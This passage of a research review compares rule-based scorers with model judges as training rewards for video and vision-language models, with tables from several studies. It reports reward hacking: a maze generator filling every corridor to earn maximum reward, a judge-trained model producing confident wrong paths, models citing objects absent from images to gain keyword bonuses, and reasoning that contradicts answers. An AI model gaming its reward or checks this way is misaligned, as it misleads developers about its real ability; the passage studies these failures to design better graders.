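The unseen tasks are a better test because each has its own scorer, so the model can't have learned that scorer's particular weaknesses. But the same group wrote all the scorers, using similar methods, and some learned behaviors raise scores on many tasks. Several of the published formulas deduct points for changes in the scene or sudden jumps. In a task of moving two objects to their outlines, the scorer multiplies the result by the share of frames in which it can track each object. A model that learned to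 draw objects that are easy to track could score higher on new tasks of this kind without solving them any better.

Xu and colleagues report no human ratings or outside benchmark results for the models they trained with reinforcement learning. They tested a larger generator on seven outside benchmarks, including BabyVision-Gen, but it had only supervised training, so its results can't show which kind of reward is better.

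A higher score probably reflects some real improvement, because the scorers agreed with human raters more often than any judge in the study did. However, the study doesn't measure that agreement on outputs from models trained with the scorers' rewards. Such training can steer a model towards outputs that a scorer overrates, which would make the scorer less accurate on that model than on others.

### The lead under other sampling methods

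The main comparison samples both models' test videos with CPS at η = 0.7, as in training. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with other amounts of fresh noise and with two deterministic methods, Euler and UniPC. The last three columns give the scorer-trained model's lead over the judge-trained model:

| Sampling in the test | Scorer reward | Judge reward | Lead, all tasks | Lead, training tasks | Lead, unseen tasks |
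|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, η = 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.482 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.000 |
| CPS, η = 0.3 | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| CPS, η = 0.7 | 0.548 | 0.508 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| CPS, η = 0.9 | 0.539 | 0.509 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Euler | 0.522 | 0.488 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| UniPC | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the scorer-trained model has the higher overall score in every row. Its lead on the training tasks is also stable, but its lead on unseen tasks ranges from 0 to 0.032 and is largest at the setting used in training. Both a shared scorer and ordinary practice on the training tasks would produce a lead that persists mainly on those tasks, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

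The unseen half of the benchmark is also small, with 250 problems. If the difference between the two models' scores on a single problem had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error for the average difference would be about 0.037, larger than any lead in the last column. Xu and colleagues give no error margins and report a single run with each reward, so it is unclear how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

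The sampling method also affects the comparison with supervised training. Xu and colleagues tested the supervised model with UniPC and 50 denoising steps, but tested the scorer-trained and judge-trained models mainly with CPS and 30 steps. With UniPC and 30 steps, the scorer-trained model's lead over the supervised model shrinks from 0.045 to 0.019, and the judge-trained model falls slightly behind the supervised model.

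### A maze experiment with a weaker judge

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on mazes and found a much larger difference. They also used Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and started from a version trained on solution videos. Their judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model about a quarter the size of the one in VBVR-Pro. The table gives their results in per cent:

| Training | Follows the whole shortest route | Reaches the goal | Correct steps before the first mistake |
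|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
| Judge reward | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Scorer reward, whole route only | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Scorer reward, with partial credit | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

Training on the judge's rewards made the model worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues report that the model learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along a plausible but wrong path. In one example, the judge gave a visibly glitchy video a perfect score and wrote that it had no glitches.

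This result is strong evidence against using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge, but weak evidence against judges in general. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than guessing on parts of M-JudgeBench, while training with the larger judge in VBVR-Pro produced a small gain. Both outcomes fit the theory of noisy rewards, in which training makes a model worse only if the judge is bad enough.

The test again overlaps with the reward, because the scorer rewards both following the shortest route and taking correct steps. The scorer does not reward reaching the goal, and on that measure the model trained with it did no better than the starting model. That model still did far better than the judge-trained model at reaching the goal, so the overlap can't explain the whole difference between the two rewards.

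The scorer's rewards didn't help on every kind of maze. On mazes with curved paths, the share of videos that followed the whole shortest route fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, that share rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the score for keeping the background intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. With the published weights, the average Sokoban reward would have risen from about 0.42 to 0.47, because the route gains outweighed the damage to the background. A rule-based reward can therefore rise while part of the output gets worse, even when the formula includes a measure of that part.

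### Rule-based rewards compared with imitation

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* has no judge-trained model, so it tests only whether a scorer's rewards improve on imitation. The researchers trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B on 30,000 puzzles of three kinds: mazes, Sokoban and FlowFree, in which the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid and don't cross. After five passes through the solution videos, they continued either with five more passes or with one pass of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test puzzles of each kind that the model solved:

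| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passes of imitation | 66.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Ten passes of imitation | 69.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Five passes, then scorer reward | 72.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

Additional imitation training improved the model's performance only on mazes, while training with the scorer's rewards improved it on mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban. The model still failed more than 90% of the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles.

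The form of the reward also mattered. When the scorer gave 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for anything else, the success rate on mazes rose to 72.9%, as high as with partial credit. On FlowFree, it was still 2.5% after 1,000 steps. The model produced 16 rollouts per puzzle, and if each had a 2.4% chance of success, about two-thirds of the puzzles would have no successful rollout and provide no training signal. A comparison between a scorer and a judge should therefore let both give partial credit to the same extent, or it may measure the effect of partial credit instead.

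In the same experiments, the generator exploited the scorer in a run without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. It filled every corridor of a maze with the path colour. This connected the start to the goal without crossing a wall, so the scorer gave it the maximum reward.

A person would reject that answer, but the study's success measure might accept it, because it too checks for a connected path that crosses no wall. Precision, the share of the drawn path that lies on the correct route, would be low for such an answer. The final model, trained with the penalty, had a precision of 82.1% on mazes, compared with 80.2% before reinforcement learning, so it evidently wasn't filling the corridors. Xu and colleagues trained without this penalty because they saw no consistent benefit from it, so the lack of an independent check on their models matters more.

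The final model also scored 60.2 out of 100 on VBVR's unseen tasks, compared with 26.2 for a different generator, CogVideoX1.5. The paper gives no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

### Where judges did better

Rule-based rewards work badly when the rule doesn't check the relevant fact. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. In one set of tasks, the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones, and the researchers used three deterministic rewards. The simplest checked only the structure of the answer and favoured refusals. The second also searched for keywords from the reference answer, and the third added a search for words describing visual evidence.

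After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, identified answers that exploited the reward. The table gives their share, in per cent, for the smallest model trained, which has 2 billion parameters:

| Reward | Clear cases | With ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| With answer keywords | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7 | 36.7 |

Checking the answer helped, but adding a bonus for evidence keywords made exploitation more common. The model could earn the bonus by mentioning objects it had not found in the image. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a judge check the evidence instead, and exploitation fell.

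The keywords and the judge checked evidence on different tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison. The evaluation also has the same weakness as VBVR-Pro's, with the roles reversed, because Qwen3-VL-235B both gave the rewards on chart questions and measured exploitation. If it fails to detect a certain kind of false evidence, it will reward the model for producing that evidence and then fail to count it as exploitation.

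Even so, the result is consistent with the others. A keyword search is as deterministic as VBVR-Pro's scorers, but it doesn't use the image, so it can't check the visual facts the answer depends on.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports that rewards learned from a multimodal model's preferences beat rewards designed by people on several control and game tasks. In these tasks, the reward has to guide a long series of actions, so the result may not apply to grading a finished answer.

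Rules can also help to train judges. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a model to check whether an image matches a prompt and to point out errors. A program can grade a box drawn around an error by comparing it with the correct box, whereas a written explanation may need another model to grade it. According to the paper, using boxes prevents reward exploitation and speeds up training. The advantage comes from choosing an output that a rule can check, which isn't possible for every task.

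### What a fair test would need

Comparing the two kinds of training mainly requires a measure of success that was not used as a reward in either. People could compare videos from the scorer-trained and judge-trained models without knowing which model made which video. If they preferred one model's videos 55% of the time, excluding ties, about 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than Xu and colleagues collected for their study of graders.

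Researchers should also use the best judge they reasonably can, meaning a strong model given the stored solution and specific criteria for each task. The judge in BabyVision-Gen worked this way and made few mistakes. At an assumed price of one cent per video, grading 2.25 million videos would cost about $22,500, so a test on fewer problems might be more practical.

Training settings that suit a rule-based scorer may not suit a judge, whose rewards vary between runs and may allow more drift. Researchers should therefore tune the learning rate, the amount of fresh noise and the penalty for moving away from the original model separately for each reward. They should also repeat each run several times and compare the models both after the same number of steps and after the same computing time.

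Xu and colleagues could also run a check without training new models, by having a strong judge from another model family grade both models' test videos. If the scorer-trained model won under that judge too, the shared scorers couldn't account for its whole lead. If it lost, people would have to watch the videos to find out which grader was wrong.

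## Limits of rule-based scorers, and graders that combine rules with models

Rule-based scorers have four main limits. They need tasks with a checkable answer, they can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, their scores can come to agree less with human judgment as models change, and models can pass their checks without doing the task properly. Several newer graders use a model for part of the grading to get around these limits.

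### Tasks without a checkable answer

VBVR-Pro's scorers depend on the solution that a program stores with each puzzle, but an ordinary photograph has no stored solution. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for example, a model has to work out whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why a person in a video stops running after a bus. The model answers in its own words, and no list of accepted phrases could cover every good explanation.

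These questions still have correct answers. People wrote a question, a reference answer and criteria for each task, and reviewers checked them in three rounds. The reviewers rejected tasks that were ambiguous or needed only sharp eyesight, and kept 522 of the 3,466 proposed. Their checks established the correct answers, as a solver does for a maze. A rule-based program could store those answers, but it couldn't recognise a correct response that was worded differently.

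The quality of reasoning is even harder to specify. Xu and colleagues compared the 150 new tasks in VBVR-Pro with the 150 they had reworked from VBVR. A program could measure visual complexity by counting separate regions of colour, and the median was 80 for the new tasks and 12 for the reworked ones. But the metadata doesn't record how much reasoning a task requires, so they used a blinded comparison of pairs, in which the new task was judged to require more reasoning in 113 of 150 cases.

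They also depended on model judges to show that training a generator on their puzzles improves its performance on outside benchmarks. They tested it on seven and list six of those as scored entirely by model judges, although one of the six, VideoThinkBench, uses programs to score many of its puzzles. The generator improved on all seven. On MME-CoF-Pro, which includes real-world scenes, its score rose from 24.8 to 48.4.

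If such gains are real, coverage matters less for training than for evaluation. Designers can train a model on checkable puzzles and hope the skills carry over to photographs, but a benchmark of photographs has to grade answers about photographs.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A scorer can also reject a correct answer written in a form its designers didn't foresee. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact matching treats "a car" and "car", or "Y" and "Yes", as different answers. The rule-based mathematics graders described earlier had the same weakness.

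Designers can make the rules more flexible by having the program ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, treat 4/6 and 2/3 as equal, or compare times written in different formats. But each addition handles only one foreseen variation, and a looser rule may accept wrong answers.

The same problem arises with pictures. *GenEval* (2023) is a widely used benchmark that tests image generators with 553 short prompts asking for particular objects, counts, colours and positions. A detector finds the objects in the generated image. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies their colours, and a formula compares the boxes around two objects to determine their relative position.

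The formula can fail when a prompt asks for a suitcase under a table. A box around the table includes the space between its legs, so a correctly placed suitcase lies largely inside that box. The formula treats heavily overlapping boxes as a failure, so it would probably reject the image.

Comparing objects instead of pixels, as Xu and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve this problem. GenEval's rule already compares the positions of objects, but "under" doesn't always mean that one box is below another.

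An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, suggests that false rejections have become common on GenEval. The scorer had rejected 227 of the method's images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) met the prompt, including 29 of the 41 rejected in the colour category.

GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, since judges often miss errors in images. The audit covered only rejected images, so it can't show how many wrong images the scorer accepted. However, a much larger study with human annotators found the same tendency.

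### When a scorer ages

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgment. They generated images with eight models released over about three years, and three people checked each image against its prompt. This took 23,226 annotations, including those for a second set of images generated from rewritten prompts.

The table gives the percentage of images that people and GenEval accepted, using the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

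| Image generator | People | GenEval | Expected with fixed 15% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

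GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. That gap means it rejected about a fifth of Gemini's correct images, or more if it also accepted some wrong ones. The error is several times larger than the improvements of two or three points that new papers often report on this benchmark.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in the images. The detector learned from COCO, a collection of photographs, and images from newer generators may look too different for it to handle. GenEval's scorer always gives the same image the same score, but it can still become less accurate when the images it grades change.

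Some of the gap would appear even if the scorer hadn't become any less accurate. Suppose it always rejects 15% of correct images and accepts 15% of wrong ones. By the earlier formula for reported scores, a generator that gets p% of its images right would score 15 + 0.7 × p, which understates a strong generator's accuracy. As the last column shows, these fixed rates reproduce all eight scores to within five points. They also imply 85% agreement with people, close to the 83% that GenEval reports for older generators.

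Fixed error rates can't explain all the scores. With rewritten prompts, which add detail to the original ones, Qwen-Image scored 87.2%, but a scorer that rejects 15% of correct images can't give more than 85%. GenEval also scored Gemini and Flux lower than the calculation predicts. Its error rates therefore seem to depend on the generator, so applying the same correction to every generator wouldn't fix the ranking.

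GenEval's ranking of the eight generators shows little of the problem, since its rank correlation with the human ranking is 0.90. But GenEval places Gemini third, behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people place it first.

GenEval has also become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which leaves little room to distinguish the models. *EPIC* therefore treats GenEval as secondary to its successor, GenEval 2. Other papers still use the original, including *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), which ran it with the official detector.

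VBVR-Pro's scorers may become outdated more slowly. A generator starts from a given picture and has to keep its objects recognisable, so their appearance can vary less than in images made from text alone. But if a scorer rejects a fixed share of correct videos, those errors will matter more as generators improve. The scorers would need a new comparison with human raters for each new generation of models.

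### Smaller questions for a model

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a multimodal model that answers simple questions. Each of its 800 prompts has three to ten parts, which can be objects, properties, numbers or relations. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five parts. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, has the model judge each part separately and then combines the results by a fixed rule.

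The prompts come from templates, so their parts are known in advance and the questions can follow the same pattern every time. A model still examines the picture, which lets the grader handle unusual viewpoints. The fixed rule prevents a picture with the wrong number of pigs from getting a good overall grade, as long as the model counts them correctly.

Kamath and colleagues compared graders by how often each gave a correct image a higher score than a wrong one. Soft-TIFA did so 94.5% of the time using Qwen3-VL-8B. VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same model and 91.2% with GPT-4o. The gain is small, but it shows that dividing the task better can improve a grader more than changing its model.

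Splitting a prompt into parts makes grading less reliable when the prompt is long, because an image counts as correct only if every part is right. If the model judged each part correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all parts of a ten-part prompt correctly only about 74% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues also found that Soft-TIFA stayed close to human judgment on newer images, while VQAScore drifted away from it. They suggest that changes in image style affect simple questions less. But the model behind Soft-TIFA is also fixed, and they claim only that their benchmark is less likely to drift.

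### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

The last objection is that a model can satisfy a scorer's checks without doing the task as intended. The video generator described earlier did this by filling every corridor of a maze with the path colour. The problem is subtler for questions with text answers, because a rule that checks only the final answer does not reward reasoning that supports it.

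Kancheti and colleagues measured how training with a rule-based reward affects a model's reasoning. They used GRPO, one of the group-based methods described earlier, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about where things are in real-world images. Half of the reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, and half was for exactly matching the correct answer.

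Over 1,000 training steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model reasoned that the answer was a lamp but correctly answered "box". The scorer gives that response the same reward as a correct response with sound reasoning.

The answers improved, so this differs from a false acceptance. It matters if someone reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. The reasoning also did little for accuracy. Before any of this training, the model scored 64.2% when it answered without reasoning, only about one point below the final result.

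GPT-5.4 decided which responses were inconsistent, and Kancheti and colleagues do not report checking its decisions against human ones. However, the judge only had to compare a conclusion with an answer, which is easier than judging an image. A rise from 7% to 26% also seems too large to come from a judge with a steady error rate.

Their remedy adds three rewards for the quality of the reasoning:

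- **Consistency.** A judge that sees only text decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning.
- **Accuracy of visual claims.** A multimodal judge checks each sentence that describes the image.
- **Location.** A program compares the boxes that the model draws around objects with the correct boxes.

The first two rewards count only when the final answer is correct. Otherwise, the model could earn them by giving wrong answers with coherent explanations.

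Simply including extra rewards in the total worked less well. Adding rewards for consistency and location reduced contradictions to 4.2%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.0%. Multiplying by these rewards instead reduced accuracy to 63.5% and left 19.6% of responses inconsistent. Multiplication suits hard constraints in a maze score, but it isn't always better than addition.

Kancheti and colleagues instead compare the rollouts in a group separately on each reward and then add the results:

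advantage = answer advantage + λ₁ × consistency advantage + λ₂ × claims advantage + λ₃ × location advantage

Each λ is a weight that changes during training. The target is for 95% of correct responses to be consistent, and after each batch the weight increases by 0.05 × (target − actual share). If 75% of the correct responses in a batch were consistent, the weight would increase by 0.01. The weight falls when the share exceeds the target.

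With this method, accuracy reached 67.2%, and only 1.7% of responses contradicted themselves. The share of accurate visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. The consistency judge accounted for much of the improvement. With its reward alone, the share of contradictory responses fell to 0.5% and accuracy was 66.2%.

Qwen3-VL-30B judged the model in training and GPT-5.4 judged it in testing, so the model couldn't have scored well just by exploiting quirks of the training judge. But the two judges might share some weaknesses, such as overlooking the same false details. The improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on either judge.

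### Comparing an answer with a reference

A text-only judge can handle unexpected wording without seeing the image. Kancheti and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in their accuracy tests to find the final answer in each response and compare it with the correct one. It graded about 6,300 answers in roughly a minute.

Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of GPT-5 (kappa of 0.997), but both models could still be making the same mistakes. Short answers leave little room for disagreement, though, and the judge for BabyVision's text questions matched human graders every time.

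Kancheti and colleagues used this judge for testing but exact matching for training. This makes sense because a model can learn the accepted answer format during training. A benchmark also tests models from other developers, which haven't had the chance to learn that format, so a strict rule could penalise them for their formatting.

The comparison is harder in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where an explanation may be partly right. The 522 tasks have 723 criteria in total, and Claude Opus 5 judges whether each answer meets every criterion for its task. People who took the test scored 93.1%. If the same judge graded their answers, it wrongly rejected at most 6.9% of them.

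The designers also tested GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos, and its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Most of the questions it still got right had two possible answers, and it picked one and invented details to support it. A judge that can't see the image can confirm that such an answer is right, but it can't tell a guess from an observation unless the invented details conflict with the reference or the criteria.

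### Extracting a fact before checking it

A response may contain some facts that a program can check and others that it can't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the work accordingly. Their method, RLR3, grades a response in five steps:

1. **Write the rubric.** Several strong models see the image, the question and the reference answer, and each proposes criteria. Another step merges these and keeps those that most of the models support. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3.
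2. **Choose a path.** If a criterion concerns a value that the response should state, such as a time or an option letter, a program will check it. A judge handles the rest.
3. **Extract the value.** A language model copies the relevant value from the response. It doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake.
4. **Grade each criterion.** The program compares the extracted value with the correct one. For the other criteria, the same language model acts as a judge and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing the response with a written reference.
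5. **Combine the grades.** The score is a weighted sum, but it becomes 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them.

The program has six kinds of check: text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. Yu and colleagues don't allow it to check a judgment presented as a value. For example, the extractor can't report "true" for the claim that a man is wearing a red hat and have the program confirm that value, because the program would only be repeating the model's opinion.

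Suppose a question asks what time a station clock shows and how the model can tell that it is evening. The time is an essential criterion with a weight of 3, and the explanation is an additional criterion with a weight of 1. A response with the wrong time and a good explanation would earn a quarter of the marks under a plain weighted sum, but RLR3 gives it 0.

Before combining the grades, RLR3 also stretches small differences between rollouts. For example, if three rollouts score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 for copying a line of text, all above the pass mark, their scores become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This gives training a clearer signal about which copy is best.

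The stretching can cause the rule in the last step to give 0 to a response with high original scores. If a response scores 0.95 on two essential texts and another rollout scores 0.99 on both, the stretched scores count the first response as only partly meeting both criteria, so it gets 0. This may be tolerable in training, which only compares rollouts for the same question, but the score would be misleading on a benchmark.

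A program could check 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues collected to train the grader, and about 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion. The judge still had to grade the other 39% of the criteria, even though the questions came from collections built largely around checkable answers.

### RLR3 compared with plain rules

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of visual questions, once with a rule-based reward for the final answer and once with RLR3. The table gives average scores on 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5.

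| Training questions | Plain rules | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

RLR3 had a higher average score than plain rules with each training collection, but it did not score higher on every benchmark. After training on ViRL, it scored 93.2 on a counting test, compared with 87.3 for plain rules. After training on DeepVision, it scored 76.4 on DynaMath, a mathematics test, while plain rules scored 80.0. Yu and colleagues write that the gain was smaller on OpenMMR than on the other two collections, but in their results it was the largest.

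The benchmarks use their own answers and graders, so the test doesn't use the same scorer as the reward, whereas VBVR-Pro's does. But Yu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on these 15 benchmarks, which somewhat inflates both results. Each result also comes from one training run.

They also observed that plain rules often helped early in training and then stopped helping or made the model worse, while the gains from RLR3 tended to last longer. With plain rules, the model may have learned to satisfy a narrow check, or it may have overfit to a limited set of questions.

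RLR3 rewards intermediate facts as well as the final answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mixed grader from that of the extra criteria. A program that checked those facts alone might have produced much of the gain.

### RLR3 compared with a plain judge

Yu and colleagues didn't train a model with a judge for every criterion. They instead tested how often different versions of the grader gave credit that a response hadn't earned. They made 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The table gives false acceptance rates in per cent:

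| Kind of response | RLR3 | Judge for every criterion | Image visible | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 15.7 |
| Off topic | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Designed to deceive | 18.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 |

In one example, the question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response refers to "the main heat exchange vessel" but never names the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program gave 0. The judge noted the missing word but gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does.

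Showing the grader the image made it more likely to accept a bad response. Yu and colleagues suspect that the grader inferred the answer from the image and then credited the response with that answer. This supports the decision to hide the image when a good reference exists. The grader would still need the image to check visual details that the reference doesn't mention.

The differences are only a few points, and with 250 responses of each kind, some could be due to chance. But RLR3 had the lowest rate in every row. On ordinary responses, all four versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, with the plain judge slightly ahead. Testing only ordinary responses would therefore have missed RLR3's advantage, which matters most in training.

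Extracting a value for a program to check doesn't stop every response designed to deceive. For such responses, the false acceptance rate was 21.4% on the criteria that a program checks and 13.7% on those that the judge grades. These rates don't show that judging is safer, because the two groups contain different criteria. The errors on program-checked criteria do show that the program can be only as reliable as the value it receives. If a response works out several candidate answers and chooses the wrong one, the extractor may pick out the right one, and the program will accept the response.

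The language model also needed training, which raised the share of criteria it handled correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. Even then, it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of several strong models, so errors common to those models wouldn't show up.

### Choosing a grader for each task

A simpler combination is to use programs for some tasks and judges for others. Xu and colleagues say that V-ReasonBench, a 2025 benchmark for video generators, relies mainly on judges and uses programs for selected tasks or aspects of the output. They say the same of Uni-MMMU and MIRA, which test models that produce both text and images.

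V-ReasonBench shows why it is attractive to grade some tasks with programs and others with model judges. Its 13 tasks include Sudoku, where a program can compare digits, and visual analogies, where a correct answer may be harder to specify. But an average over all the tasks mixes scores from graders with different error rates. If the judges are more lenient than the programs, a model that is good at the judged tasks will seem stronger than it is.

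Publishing the results for each task helps with this. When Xu and colleagues tested their trained generator on V-ReasonBench, its average score rose from 10.2 to 38.2. Its score rose from 2 to 76 on Sudoku and from 0 to 70 on analogies, but fell from 10 to 0 on sliding blocks. If the grader were named beside each task, readers could also see whether the gains depend on the grader.

The best choice depends mainly on the form of the answer and on whether someone already knows the solution:

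| Kind of answer | Suitable grader | Why | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter, number or box in a fixed format | Program | The comparison needs no interpretation | Correct guesses, or correct answers in another format |
| Short answer in free wording | Text judge with a reference | It recognises equivalent wording and needn't read the image | An error in the reference |
| Long answer with some checkable facts | Extractor and program for the facts, text judge for the rest | The judge decides only what a rule can't | A value that the response never gave as its answer |
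| Drawn or animated solution to a generated puzzle | Scorer written for the task | The solution and the positions of objects are known | A missing check or a badly chosen weight |
| Picture made from a written prompt | Multimodal model that answers small questions, with a fixed rule to combine them | Objects can look different and still be correct | Drift as image generators change |
| Explanation of what a photograph shows | Multimodal judge with specific criteria | Someone has to compare the claims with the image | Plausible but false details |

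The choice of grader also depends on its purpose. A benchmark has to accept correct answers from models its designers have never seen, so flexible matching is worth some extra risk. In training, a model can adapt to a strict format and can learn to exploit a lenient grader. The same question may therefore need a text judge in a benchmark and an exact rule in training, as in the work of Kancheti and colleagues.
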